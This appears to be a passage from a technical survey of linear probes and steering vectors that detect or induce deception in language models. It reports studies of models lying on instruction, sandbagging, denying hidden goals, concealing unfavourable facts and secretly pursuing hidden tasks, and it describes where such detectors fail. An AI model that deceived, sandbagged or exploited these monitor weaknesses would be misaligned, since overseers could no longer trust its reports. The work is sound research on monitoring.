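Natarajan and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 57 pairs of prompts. Sixteen pairs target types of deception from a published taxonomy, such as bluffs and white lies. The pair for concealment, for instance, contrasts being open about the basis for a claim with hiding that basis. Another 34 rephrase the general contrast between honesty and dishonesty, and seven are controls about harmless behaviour such as joking.

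The share of variance attributed to a choice depends on how much its options differ. The prompts range from a blunt order to lie to subtle changes of emphasis, whereas the three layers all come from the middle or later part of the model. If the 2,000 probes included the control pairs, they alone would have widened the spread in performance, since a probe for joking is unlikely to detect lies. The 70.6% figure therefore applies to this set of options. It also doesn't measure the effect of choosing between averaging and fitting weights, because every probe was a logistic regression.

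The test data may also have favoured the prompts. The analysis used 150 examples from three datasets. In at least two of them, instructed deception and the convincing game, the prompt asks for the lie, so recognizing an instruction is useful for detecting it.

The small effect of the training facts is consistent with other work. *Rift* (2026) reports that a logistic regression probe on Qwen2.5-1.5B reached an AUROC of 1.000 whenever it was trained on one subject, such as history, and tested on another. The paper warns that the probe may have learned the prompt template that all the subjects shared, which could explain why changing the subject did not lower its score.

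Jayabahu found that rewording a prompt can change what a probe learns even when the task stays the same. He wrote 15 versions of an instruction to deceive rivals in the secret-bit game. He first trained a separate probe for each version on conversations with allies, where the truth was the right answer. When he tested these probes on conversations with rivals, their AUROCs for the true bit ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. When he instead trained a single probe under one version and applied it to the other 14, the AUROCs ranged only from 0.875 to 1.000. Much of the wording's apparent effect on the model was therefore an effect on the probe.

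### Matching probes to types of deception

Natarajan and colleagues next compared probes on 10 datasets of Gemma's own responses. The baseline probe, trained on the usual honesty instructions, had an average AUROC of 0.689. The single probe that did best on held-out validation examples averaged 0.721, a gain of 0.032. Choosing the best of the 16 taxonomy probes separately for each dataset, after seeing the results, gave an average of 0.797, a gain of 0.108 over the baseline.

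| Dataset | Baseline | Best taxonomy probe |
|---|---|---|
| MASK, known facts | 0.374 | 0.697 |
| MASK, doubling down on a lie | 0.565 | 0.727 |
| Sandbagging | 0.518 | 0.657 |
| MASK, disinformation | 0.842 | 0.901 |
| Convincing game | 0.984 | 0.985 |

MASK is a benchmark of lies told under pressure, and sandbagging means deliberately doing badly on a test. The first row, where the baseline inverts, accounts for almost a third of the total gain across the 10 datasets.

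One of the MASK prompts casts the model as a Boeing spokesperson who must protect the company's reputation. The baseline probe flagged a truthful answer to this prompt as deceptive, but a probe trained on instructions to state the opposite of a fact did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the baseline flags the truth as deceptive when the role calls for a lie. It may also have responded to the pressure in the prompt, which is the same whether or not the model lies.

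The gain of 0.108 overstates what a user could achieve, partly because of chance. The sandbagging data contain 74 honest and 127 deceptive responses, so the AUROC of a useless probe has a standard error of about 0.04. The best of 16 useless probes would average about 0.57 if their errors were independent. Some of the probes give highly correlated scores, which reduces this effect, but chance could still account for much of the gain on that dataset. It could not account for a gain as large as the 0.323 on known facts.

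Picking the best probe for a dataset also requires labelled lies of the right kind, which a user would not have. Anyone who did have them could train a probe on them directly. When Natarajan and colleagues trained probes this way, the AUROC was at least 0.993 on nine of the 10 datasets, although such probes may rely on quirks of the data.

In the first of two checks on the hindsight result, they chose the best taxonomy probe on half of each dataset and ranked all 16 probes on the other half. The chosen probe came first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6% expected by chance. The differences between probes are therefore partly real, but choosing a probe this way still requires labelled lies from the target dataset.

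The second check comes closer to real use. For each of the 16 types in the published taxonomy, the researchers prompted the model to behave that way or not, and tested every probe on the responses. The matching probe ranked in the top three for 8 types, compared with about three types expected by chance, and beat the baseline for 12. But the test responses also came from explicit instructions, worded differently from the training prompts. A probe that only detected an instruction to evade a question would pass this test but miss a model that evaded one unprompted.

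### What carries over to a difference of means

The concern about instructions carries over directly, because it comes from the labels. Suppose that being told to deceive adds a vector $\iota$ to the activation, that actually lying adds a further vector $\ell$, and that the model lies in a share $q$ of the cases where it is told to. The difference of means is then

$$d = \iota + q\,\ell .$$

It contains the whole effect of the instruction but only part of the effect of lying. In Natarajan and colleagues' training data, the model writes nothing, so $q$ is zero unless reading the inserted reply puts the model in the same state as lying would.

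Failed lies could help separate the effect of the instruction, $\iota$, from the effect of lying, $\ell$. On questions where the model lied, the average deceptive activation minus the average honest one gives $\iota+\ell$. On questions where it failed to lie, the same subtraction gives $\iota$. Subtracting the second result from the first leaves $\ell$. This method assumes that the effects add, and it needs a better check for lies than a text match. Neither study tried it. For logistic regression, the equivalent would be to train only on answers given under the deceptive instruction, labelled by whether the model lied.

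*Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (Luikham, 2026) compares two difference-of-means directions for Llama-3.1-70B, one built from lies the model told on instruction and the other from lies it told because the scenario gave it an incentive. Over the response tokens at layer 35, the two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.519 for fabrications and 0.435 for omissions, against about 0.011 for unrelated directions. If each direction consists of a shared part and an unrelated part, the shared part makes up roughly half of its squared length. At the last token of the prompt, before the model had lied, the cosines were only 0.052 and 0.008. This is consistent with the instructed direction reflecting the instruction at first and partly reflecting lying later. But logistic regression also found little trace of uninstructed deception at that token, so the direction built from uninstructed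 lies may be mostly noise there.

Luikham's detection results come from logistic regression. When trained on uninstructed lies, the classifier had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed ones. When trained on instructed lies, it reached 0.918 at best on uninstructed ones, compared with 0.981 when trained and tested on uninstructed lies. Instructed examples thus contain a usable signal, but a detector trained on them is somewhat less accurate on uninstructed lies, which matter more in practice.

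The numbers from Kumar's style tests do not carry over to difference-of-means vectors, since logistic regression can rely on small, consistent cues that barely affect an average. The benefit of varied training data should carry over, at least in part. With equal numbers of examples from $k$ styles, the difference of means is the average of the differences within each style. Averaging preserves what the styles share and shrinks a cue that appears in only one of them to $1/k$ of its size. Logistic regression can give such a cue no weight at all, provided other features separate the classes. Training on more styles would not remove the instruction from either detector, because every style includes it.

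### One general detector or several targeted ones

Natarajan and colleagues conclude that organizations should decide which kinds of deception concern them and build a probe for each. Transfer between datasets can be poor. Kumar's 27B probe for instructed false answers had an AUROC of 0.460 on role-played deception and 0.147 on answers that contradicted the model's beliefs. Training it at the layer that suited the target dataset did not help on average.

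*AgentDecept* (2026) tested linear probes on transcripts of AI agents using tools. A probe for falsified information had an AUROC of 0.979 and caught 56.8% of cases at a 2% false-alarm rate. A combined detector for falsification, concealment and equivocation had an AUROC of 0.943 and caught 35.9%. Because the combined detector also had to catch concealment and equivocation, the gap does not measure only the accuracy lost by making a detector more general.

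Several detectors also raise more false alarms than one. If each of 16 independent probes flags 1% of honest answers, together they flag about 15%. Keeping the total at 1% requires a stricter cutoff for each probe, and recall at strict cutoffs is already low. Overlap between probes would reduce this increase. The scores of Natarajan and colleagues' probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies had correlations of 0.84 or more, but probes that overlap this much are hardly separate detectors.

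A general direction can exist even when a detector transfers poorly from one dataset to another, as Ying and colleagues' jointly trained probe showed. They also found directions specific to each kind of statement. After they removed the general directions from the activations, they could still separate true from false statements within each kind, but the new directions did little better than chance on the other kinds. A detector trained on one kind of lie can learn any mixture of general and specific directions.

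*Telling FIBS* makes the best case for a general detector. Its training set has 163,016 transcripts from 28 families of falsehood, most with a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" After a false answer, "Yes" is a lie and "No" is honest; after a true answer, the reverse is true. Neither the word nor an earlier instruction to lie reveals the label, a separation that Kumar's data lacked.

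Probes trained on this set distinguished two fine-tuned models' denials of a hidden goal, one a lie and the other honest, with an AUROC of 0.995. The AUROC alone would be weak evidence, because two fine-tuned models may differ along almost any direction. But a threshold set on the training distribution also caught 94% of the lies and flagged 3% of the honest denials. The probes were small transformers that read many layers and tokens, so a difference of means or logistic regression might not perform as well. The training set covers only false statements, so a targeted probe could still be useful for deception by omission or by misleading truths.

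The "universal" probe that Natarajan and colleagues report is the best of many probes, each trained on a single pair of prompts. Its modest gain of 0.032 shows that no one pair works for every kind of deception. A single detector might still do so, because they did not test a probe trained on all their prompt pairs together.

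## Trained classifiers with fewer or more degrees of freedom

The difference of means uses only two averages from its training data. Logistic regression can adjust every weight, and its penalty limits how far the weights depart from the difference of means. Researchers can restrict a classifier further by training it on only a few directions of each activation, or give it more freedom by letting it learn which tokens and layers to use. A detector with more freedom can more closely fit both the training lies and any other features that happen to accompany them.

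### Two directions for truth and polarity

Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, wanted a detector that would still work on negated statements. They approximate the activation for statement $j$ in dataset $i$ as

$$\hat a_{ij} = \mu_i + \tau_{ij}\,t_G + \tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P .$$

Each dataset covers one topic in one polarity, and $\mu_i$ is the average activation for dataset $i$. The label $\tau_{ij}$ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and $p_i$ is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. The direction $t_G$ points from false to true in both polarities. The direction $t_P$ reverses with polarity, like Marks and Tegmark's "close association" feature: true statements lie further along it than false ones when the statements are affirmative, and less far when they contain a negation.

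Bürger and colleagues find both directions by least squares. Let $d_{\text{aff}}$ and $d_{\text{neg}}$ be the true-minus-false differences of means for affirmative and negated statements. If the data are balanced, the solution is

$$t_G=\tfrac14\,(d_{\text{aff}}+d_{\text{neg}}),\qquad t_P=\tfrac14\,(d_{\text{aff}}-d_{\text{neg}}),$$

so $t_G$ is parallel to the ordinary difference of means over the combined data.

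Their detector, TTPD (Training of Truth and Polarity Direction), then uses logistic regression to find a direction that separates affirmative from negated statements. It projects each activation onto that direction and onto $t_G$, and fits a final logistic regression, with only two weights and an offset, to the two scores. With balanced data, TTPD is therefore a difference of means whose threshold shifts with the polarity of the statement.

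The table gives accuracies for LLaMA3-8B-Instruct at layer 12. All the detectors learned from simple factual statements.

| Detector | Statements on new topics | Role-play lies |
|---|---|---|
| TTPD | 93.9% | 93.8% |
| Difference of means | 92.2% | 90.5% |
| Logistic regression | 94.6% | 79% |
| Contrast-consistent search | 84.8% | 73% |

The role-play test has 26 scenarios, each in two versions, one with an incentive to lie and one without. In one scenario, an estate agent is selling a house with hidden termites. The model gave four answers to each version, and the test uses only the 49 that were clearly lies and the 55 that were clearly truthful.

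Logistic regression was slightly more accurate than the other methods on statements like its training data but much less accurate on the lies. Its accuracy on the lies also varied more across random training samples, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, compared with 1.5 for TTPD and the difference of means. We would expect this if the extra degrees of freedom led it to overfit the training sample. However, accuracy also depends on the threshold, so logistic regression may have ranked the answers better than its 79% accuracy suggests. TTPD classified only three or four more of the 104 answers correctly than the difference of means did, too few to show that the polarity score helps with lies.

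Later work suggests that polarity matters mainly in early layers and weaker models. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) reports that $t_P$ explained about 38% of the truth-related variance at layer 7 and $t_G$ about 10%, but that $t_G$ explained more than $t_P$ by the middle layers. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) found that the truth direction for affirmative statements and the general one are more alike in more capable models. On Llama-3.1-8B, TTPD's outputs resembled those of the difference of means, as expected from the algebra above. In Moustafa and colleagues' tests on Mistral, a detector of this kind did no better than chance on average.

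### Selecting principal components

Bürger and colleagues used labels for truth and polarity to choose their two directions. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (Yoo and Skapars, 2026) instead restricts a classifier to some of the principal components of its training data, much as Mahadik and Skapars did with persona coordinates.

They trained on 172 deceptive and 59 honest role-play answers, using activations from layer 15 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct averaged over each answer. They kept the first 100 principal components and fitted logistic regression to selected subsets of them. They used three test sets, one on sandbagging, one on a stock trader's report about a trade based on inside information, and one on the same trader's later denial that it had used such information.

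| Classifier | Insider trading report | Sandbagging |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on role-play, full activations | 0.706 | 0.606 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen by a language model | 0.881 | 0.662 |
| Trained on role-play, components chosen with test-set labels | 0.929 | 0.832 |
| Trained on the test dataset, all 100 components | 0.936 | 0.869 |

The numbers are AUROCs. On the confirmation dataset, the full-activation classifier already scored 0.874, which left little room to compare the methods. The last row, from cross-validation, shows that the 100 components contain enough information to detect the lies in both datasets, but the classifier trained on role-play used them badly.

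Yoo and Skapars used labels to choose components. They started with none and repeatedly added the one that most improved AUROC on the target dataset, fitting the weights on role-play data each time. They stopped when no addition raised AUROC by more than 0.001, which left 8 to 15 components on average. They scored each selection on a fifth of the target data held out from the search, so the results are not inflated. But the search still needs labelled examples of the kind of lie to be detected.

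Yoo and Skapars conclude that a small transferable subspace exists, but the search may have found something less general. Principal components are uncorrelated in the training data, so dropping one should leave the weights on the others roughly unchanged. The search is therefore close to using the target labels to choose which of 100 fixed weights to set to zero. Even if the weights learned from the role-play data had random signs, about half would have the right sign for the target, and the search could keep those. Repeating the search after shuffling the role-play labels would show how much of the improvement arises this way.

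The selected components also show little sign of a shared subspace. When Yoo and Skapars ran the search on each full dataset, the selections for the two insider-trading datasets had no components in common. Across all three datasets, five components were selected more than once, compared with about four expected from random selections of the same sizes. One of the five mainly distinguishes language about medical leave from language about project updates, a contrast that is unlikely to indicate insider trading.

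The other selection method uses no test data. For each component, Yoo and Skapars gave GPT-5-mini the eight role-play examples with the highest scores and the eight with the lowest. The model described the contrast and rated from 1 to 10 how useful it would be for detecting deception elsewhere. They instructed it to give low ratings to surface cues and task-specific phrasing. No component received a rating above 6, so they kept the 19 that were rated 6 in two separate runs. One of the 19 components contrasts denying or deflecting with providing details.

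This selection closed 78% of the gap between full activations and the label-guided search on the insider-trading reports, but only 25% on sandbagging. It also beat the 19 components with the most variance and the 81 that the language model had not selected. Random sets of 19 would be another useful control. Still, the improvement of 0.175 on the insider-trading reports is good evidence that restricting a classifier can help even without labels from the new setting. Yoo and Skapars also chose the layer without using the test sets. They took layer 15 from Ying and colleagues, who had chosen it by transfer between kinds of true and false statement.

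### Learning which tokens to read

Averaging over an answer gives every token the same weight, which dilutes a short lie. An attention-based probe learns the weights. It has a query vector $q$ that determines how much each token counts, and a second vector $w$ that classifies the weighted average:

$$\alpha_t=\frac{e^{q\cdot h_t}}{\sum_{s} e^{q\cdot h_s}},\qquad \text{score}=w\cdot\Big(\sum_t \alpha_t h_t\Big)+b .$$

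If $q$ is zero, every token counts equally and this becomes an ordinary linear probe. Suppose 5 of an answer's 100 tokens contain the lie. If $q\cdot h_t$ is higher by 3 on those tokens than on the rest, their combined weight rises from 5% to about 51%. Adding $q$ roughly doubles the number of parameters, and training has to find $q$ and $w$ together.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, tested whether the extra parameters help on narrow training data. They put each of 306 true facts after an instruction to be honest and again after an instruction to be deceptive, cut off the last five words of each fact, and trained detectors on activations from layer 12 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

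| Detector | Held-out facts | AI Liar | Roleplaying | Roleplaying lies caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means, averaged over tokens | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.654 | 1.6% |
| Logistic regression, averaged over tokens | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.706 | 7.8% |
| Attention-based probe | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.657 | 4.9% |

The middle three columns are AUROCs. AI Liar has 54 examples in which the honest and deceptive answers are identical and only the system prompt differs, as in the training data. In the 742 Roleplaying examples, the answers differ, and the attention-based probe did no better than the difference of means and worse than logistic regression.

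The probe could not have learned much about where lies occur from these training data, because the replies contain no lies. The contrast comes from the instruction and may affect every token. All three detectors also separated the held-out facts perfectly, so results on this kind of data could not show which of them had learned a more general feature.

Learned weights were more useful for detecting sycophancy, where the honest and sycophantic replies differed mainly in the final answer. In one example, the probe put 38% of its weight on that answer. On mathematics, a new subject, it scored 0.861, compared with 0.825 for averaged logistic regression and 0.802 for the averaged difference of means. But a difference of means that used only the last token scored 0.879, so for replies with such a regular structure, choosing the token in advance worked at least as well as learning which tokens to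 weight.

### Attention with broader training data

*Telling FIBS* tests freer detectors with far more data, the 163,016 transcripts described earlier. It compares four designs, each using six layers between 30% and 90% of the model's depth:

- **Linear ensemble:** a logistic regression at each layer, reading the last token before the end-of-turn marker and averaging the layers that fit the training data well enough.
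- **Neural network ensemble:** the same arrangement with a small two-layer network in place of logistic regression.
- **Covariance probe:** a linear classifier on the average activation and on how its features vary together across tokens, after combining the layers.
- **Axial probe:** a small transformer that attends across tokens and then across layers.

The main test used AI agents instructed to pursue a hidden task alongside the user's. After each step, the researchers asked a follow-up question such as "Did you do anything the user did not ask you to do?" and scored the difference between the detector's readings for "Yes" and "No". On all the larger models except Kimi K3, the AUROCs of the four designs were within 0.05 of each other. On Kimi K3, the axial and covariance probes reached 0.98, the neural network ensemble 0.94 and the linear ensemble 0.89.

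The neural network and linear ensembles use the same activations, so the 0.05 gap between them probably comes from the network's ability to fit a curved boundary. Reading more tokens and combining layers may account for much of the other 0.04. The simple designs may do nearly as well on the other large models because of the follow-up question. The model's attention has already gathered information from the transcript into the last token in order to process the answer.

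Attention helped more consistently in a test based on multiple-choice questions. The researchers kept questions that a model had answered the same way in all 10 neutral trials, then added a hint that sometimes made the model switch answers. The axial and covariance probes were consistently better than the two ensembles at telling the switched answers from the original ones. However, on politically sensitive questions that some models answer falsely, all four designs had AUROCs of at least 0.98 for every model except the smallest.

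A detector with no fitted weights also did well. It compared the probabilities that a model assigned to admitting and denying that it had lied. On eight fine-tuned models that deny hidden goals, its median AUROC was 0.913, against 0.908 for the axial probe. The extra capacity therefore helped little on a typical model in this test.

### A high AUROC with few lies caught

*AgentDecept* shows that a classifier with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at strict thresholds. The paper ran transcripts of tool-using agents through another model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained a logistic regression for each kind of deception on the layer 27 activations. Each transcript's score was the highest score among its tokens. A language model assigned the deception labels by comparing each agent's reports with the record of its actions.

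| False positives per neutral turn | Falsification caught | Any of the three kinds caught |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18.9% | 17.9% |
| 2% | 56.8% | 35.9% |
| 5% | 100% | 74.4% |

The falsification probe has an AUROC of 0.979, but at a 1% false positive rate it catches only 7 of the 37 falsification cases (19%, with a 95% interval of roughly 10% to 34%). At a 2% rate it catches 21 (57%, with an interval of roughly 41% to 71%). The intervals are wide because the test has so few cases. Most of the cases score between the 95th and 99th percentiles of neutral turns, so a small change in the threshold greatly changes the number caught.

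The table counts detections per transcript but false positives per turn, and an honest transcript has many turns in which to trigger an alarm. The AUROC limits how often this can happen. If a threshold catches a share $r$ of the deceptive transcripts and flags a share $f$ of the others, every missed case scores below every flagged honest transcript, so

$$\text{AUROC}\le 1-f(1-r).$$

If both measures used the same transcripts, at most 2.6% of honest transcripts were flagged at the 1% setting and 4.9% at the 2% setting.

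All these probes are logistic regressions, so the results do not show whether attention probes would detect more deception at the same thresholds. GLM-4.7-Flash also processed text that a Gemini model had written, which may have made the deception harder to detect.

### How varied the training data must be

Added freedom helps when irrelevant features predict the label in some of the training data but not in the rest. A simple calculation gives a sense of scale. Suppose there are $M$ irrelevant features, and that in each family of training examples, each feature is equally likely to be more common among the lies or among the honest answers. If the families are independent, the expected number of features that point the same way in all $k$ families is

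$$\frac{M}{2^{\,k-1}} .$$

Suppose that within each family (one kind of example), a feature unrelated to deception is equally likely to be higher or lower in the deceptive examples, independently of the other families. With 4,096 such features and 13 families, about one feature is expected to differ in the same direction in every family by chance. A detector that can also use products of pairs of features has about 8.4 million more to choose from, so it needs about 24 families to bring the expected number down to one. A detector that can use more features therefore needs more kinds of examples, and adding examples of the same kind is no substitute.

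Real datasets help less than this, because their families are not independent. If every family uses an instruction to lie, or the same question template, they count as one family for any feature that comes from the instruction or template. Hopkins and colleagues' fine-tuned detectors, which had the most freedom, transferred only modestly, although the lies in their data came from 12 settings. *Telling FIBS* used 28 families and got better transfer, but the two projects differ in too many other ways to conclude that the number of families needed is between 12 and 28.

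The *Telling FIBS* detectors kept improving as the training set grew from about 3,000 examples to 153,000. Each sample drew equally from all 28 families, so the experiment measured the benefit of adding examples to already varied data, not how many families the axial probe needs to outperform a linear one.

Researchers can check this on their own data by holding out each family in turn and comparing how well a simple detector and one with more degrees of freedom perform on it. Ying and colleagues used a similar test to set the penalty for logistic regression. They tried six values from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{4}$ and chose $10^{-4}$, a light penalty, based on how well the classifier transferred between five kinds of true and false statements.

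## Steering tests: which direction changes what the model says

A direction that separates lies from honest answers may have little effect on the model's output when added to its activations. In Zou and colleagues' work on utility and Marks and Tegmark's on factual truth, directions from logistic regression changed the model's behaviour less than difference-of-means directions did, though neither experiment involved lies. Both results fit a general fact about linear classifiers that neuroscientists worked out for brain recordings.

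### Weights and patterns

A classifier's weights show how to combine measurements to predict a label, but not how the measurements change when the label changes. *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging* (Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues, 2014) makes this distinction and uses the term "pattern" for how the measurements change with the label.

*Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* gives an example with two brain measurements. The first equals a behavioural score minus some noise, and the second is that noise. Adding the two predicts the score perfectly, so both get a weight of 1, even though the second is unrelated to behaviour. Artificially raising the second measurement would raise the predicted score without changing the behaviour.

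In linear discriminant analysis, the relation between weights and patterns is exact. The weights are $w=\Sigma^{-1}d$, so multiplying them by the covariance gives back the difference of means:

$$\Sigma w = d .$$

Here $\Sigma$ is the covariance within the classes. Haufe and colleagues' method uses the covariance of all the data, which for balanced classes is $\Sigma+\tfrac14 dd^{\top}$. The result has a different length but the same direction:

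$$\left(\Sigma+\tfrac14 dd^{\top}\right)w = \left(1+\tfrac14\,d\cdot w\right)d .$$

In the earlier constructed example, where $d=(2,0)$, the corrected weights were proportional to $(1.32,\,-0.90)$, and the second weight only cancelled the nuisance. Adding these weights to an activation lowers its second coordinate, on which true and false statements do not differ. Multiplying them by the covariance gives $(0.5,\,0)$, which points along $d$.

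Multiplying a logistic regression classifier's weights by the covariance recovers $d$ only approximately, and it can overcorrect. If the classifier is heavily penalized, its weights already point nearly along $d$, so the multiplication would tilt them toward whichever nuisance feature varies most.

The right vector depends on whether it will be used for steering or lie detection. Haufe and colleagues note that a surgeon has to know where a brain function originates before removing tissue, while someone decoding brain signals to communicate with a patient mainly needs an accurate readout. Steering resembles the surgeon's task, and lie detection resembles the decoding task.

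### Why the difference of means is the safer push

Which push has the largest effect depends on how the later layers use the activation, so knowing how activations differ between lies and honest answers is not enough to find it. Suppose the later layers compute a score $\beta\cdot x+\alpha$ from the activation $x$, and the model's answer depends on that score. Adding a vector $v$ changes the score by $\beta\cdot v$, so for a given length the best push is along $\beta$. If the later layers also cancel the nuisance, $\beta$ may be parallel to the classifier's weights, and those weights would then be the best steering direction.

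The table shows how much a push of length 1 changes the score in the constructed example, for four possible readouts $\beta$, each of length 1.

| What the later layers read | Push along $d$ | Push along $w$ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the truth coordinate only | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| (0.83, −0.56), the same combination as the classifier | 0.83 | 1.00 |
| (0.6, 0.8), the nuisance direction | 0.60 | 0.04 |
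| (0.2, 0.98), mostly the second coordinate | 0.20 | −0.39 |

Researchers usually do not know $\beta$. Belrose (2023), in a blog post for EleutherAI, proves that the difference of means is the best choice in the worst case. The proof assumes that the later layers read the property linearly and that their readout predicts the researcher's labels better than a constant guess. It allows the labels to be noisy or to describe a slightly different concept from the one the model uses.

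First, $\beta\cdot d$ must be positive. If it were not, the readout's average score would be no higher for positive examples than for negative ones. The usual loss functions are convex, so replacing every score with its class average cannot increase the expected loss. Since the two averages are equal or in the wrong order, replacing both with the overall average cannot increase it either. A constant guess would therefore do at least as well as the readout, which contradicts the assumption.

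Only a push along $d$ moves the score the right way in every case. The part of $\beta$ perpendicular to $d$ can be anything, so a push with any component perpendicular to $d$ could move the score the wrong way for some readout, as the push along $w$ does in the last row.

This guarantee is weaker than "worst-case optimal" may suggest. It covers the sign of the effect but not its size, because $\beta\cdot d$ can be arbitrarily close to zero. It also does not establish which direction works better for a typical model.

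The effect of steering varies a great deal. Braun steered Llama 2-7B-Chat with difference-of-means vectors on 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable for behaviours whose positive and negative examples were better separated along $d$, and for those whose individual contrast pairs differed in similar directions. Reading and steering are therefore related, at least when both use one direction built from examples of the behaviour itself. Vectors built from different prompts for the same behaviour pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, so steering successfully with one direction does not show that it is the only one that works.

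### An early comparison on TruthfulQA

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, compared classifier weights with the difference of means on LLaMA-7B. They worked with attention heads, the parallel units in each layer that move information between tokens. They trained a logistic regression on the output of every head, using true and false answers to TruthfulQA, and selected the heads whose classifiers were most accurate. While the model wrote each token of its answer, they added

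$$\alpha\,\sigma\,\theta$$

to the output of each selected head, where $\theta$ is the direction, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the head's activations along it, and $\alpha$ sets the strength. The classifiers therefore chose where to intervene for every method, and only the direction of the push differed.

| Direction | $\alpha$ | True and informative | True | Multiple choice | KL divergence |
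|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5% | 31.6% | 25.7% | 0 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2% | 32.3% | 25.8% | 0.02 |
| Contrast-consistent search | 5 | 33.4% | 34.7% | 26.2% | 0.06 |
| Classifier weights | 15 | 34.8% | 36.3% | 27.0% | 0.06 |
| Difference of means | 20 | 42.3% | 45.1% | 28.8% | 0.27 |

The main score multiplies the share of truthful answers by the share of informative ones, so a model cannot do well by replying "I have no comment" to everything. Steering along the difference of means raised the score by 11.8 points, compared with 4.3 points for steering along the classifier weights.

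However, steering with the difference of means disturbed the model more. The KL divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text, was more than four times as high for the difference of means. For small pushes, it grows roughly with the square of the push, so the difference of means disturbed the model about twice as much. The same $\alpha$ can also give pushes of different lengths, because activations tend to vary less along directions that avoid the nuisance. In the constructed example, the standard deviation is 1.30 along $d$ and 0.51 along $w$, so the same $\alpha$ gives a push 2.6 times as long along $d$.

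The size of the push probably does not explain the whole gap. Li and colleagues tuned $\alpha$ separately for each direction, so they could have chosen a stronger push along the classifier's weights if it had scored better. They also report that the model tolerated stronger steering along the difference of means, which is a practical advantage. The random direction is a weak control because it hardly changed the model's predictions, so we don't know what a push in an irrelevant direction with a KL divergence of 0.27 would do.

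Pushing activations along a classifier's weights is the fastest way to raise the classifier's own score, but it may do little else. Even when the push changes the model's output as intended, it is weak evidence about where the model represents truth. *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025) repeats the set-up with 16 attention heads chosen by classifiers and searches for the best possible edit to them. The edit made the model about as truthful as fine-tuning the whole model did, yet the paper presents this as a case where localization clearly fails.

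Nor does TruthfulQA test lying. A model that becomes more accurate about folklore may be no less willing to mislead someone.

### Hiding an unfavourable fact

Al Zami and colleagues ran a steering test closer to lying. They gave Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct 27 role-play scenarios in which the system prompt contains an unfavourable fact and a reason to hide it. At every token, they replaced the middle-layer activation $h$ with

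$$h + c\,\lVert h\rVert\,\hat v ,$$

where $\hat v$ is the direction scaled to length 1. This makes the push the same size for every direction. They compared answers at $c=\pm0.3$, the strongest setting at which no direction broke the model.

For each scenario, one AI assistant read 11 shuffled answers without knowing how the researchers had produced them. It scored each answer 1 for full disclosure of the fact, 0.5 for partial disclosure and 0 for none. The unsteered model averaged 0.48.

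| Direction | Pushed toward honesty | Pushed toward deception | Change toward deception, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened role-play contrast | 0.61 | 0.20 | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.13) |
| Original role-play contrast | 0.57 | 0.20 | −0.28 (−0.41 to −0.15) |
| Logistic regression | 0.50 | 0.39 | −0.09 (−0.22 to 0.04) |
| Random direction 1 | 0.43 | 0.48 | 0.00 (−0.09 to 0.09) |
| Random direction 2 | 0.46 | 0.52 | 0.04 (−0.11 to 0.19) |

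The role-play contrasts clearly reduced disclosure, but the evidence that they reduced it more than logistic regression did is weaker. With 27 scenarios, a drop of 0.28 is about 7.5 fewer disclosures and a drop of 0.09 is about 2.5, a difference of only about five. The interval for logistic regression includes both zero and fairly large effects, and Al Zami and colleagues give no interval for the difference between the two methods.

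The two directions also came from different data. The difference-of-means direction was computed from role-play answers, while the classifier was trained on contrasting honesty instructions. A difference of means computed from those instructions might have been just as weak at steering as the classifier's direction.

Al Zami and colleagues add that the steered answers took on the manner of the deceptive characters. The push may have reduced disclosure by making the model talk like a spin doctor. Pushing in the honest direction had a smaller effect (0.13 for the widened contrast, with an interval starting at zero), although an average of 0.48 left plenty of room for improvement. An earlier run on Liars' Bench questions used a push that did not scale with the activation, and it had no more effect than random directions.

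They also steered with the knowledge direction in two small runs. On questions about hazardous knowledge, subtracting the direction raised the share of denials from 5% to 70%, while random directions of the same size raised it by at most 10 percentage points. The model could still give the answers it now denied knowing. Adding the direction had no usable effect. In the model trained to hide the user's gender, steering made the model reveal the secret more often than one random direction did, but this happened whether they added or subtracted the vector. A direction that represented the hidden knowledge should have opposite effects when reversed, so steering may plausibly have disrupted the trained denial instead.

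### Suppressing and inducing lies

Luikham tested steering more extensively but used only differences of means, so his results don't show whether they steer better or worse than classifier weights. He used the directions for instructed and uninstructed lies described earlier, with separate versions for fabrication and omission. He scaled each direction to length 1 and added multiples of it to every token at layers 19 to 32, then did the same with six random directions.

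GPT-4.1 Mini scored the answers for each kind of deception from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as deceptive. Luikham also labelled 120 of these answers by hand, and the hand labels matched GPT-4.1 Mini's at that cutoff 85% of the time for fabrication and 82% for omission. The table gives average scores for pushes of size 1, using directions from the last token of the prompt.

| Prompt and push | Unsteered | Direction from instructed lies | Direction from uninstructed lies | Range of random directions |
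|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentive to omit, subtracted | 49.7 | 17.4 | 14.0 | 44.7–59.9 |
| Incentive to fabricate, added | 6.2 | 84.8 | 45.9 | 3.9–7.3 |
| Told to fabricate, subtracted | 91.0 | 6.9 | 37.8 | 82.7–92.3 |
| Told to be honest, fabrication direction added | 0.4 | 78.3 | 22.4 | 0.3–0.7 |

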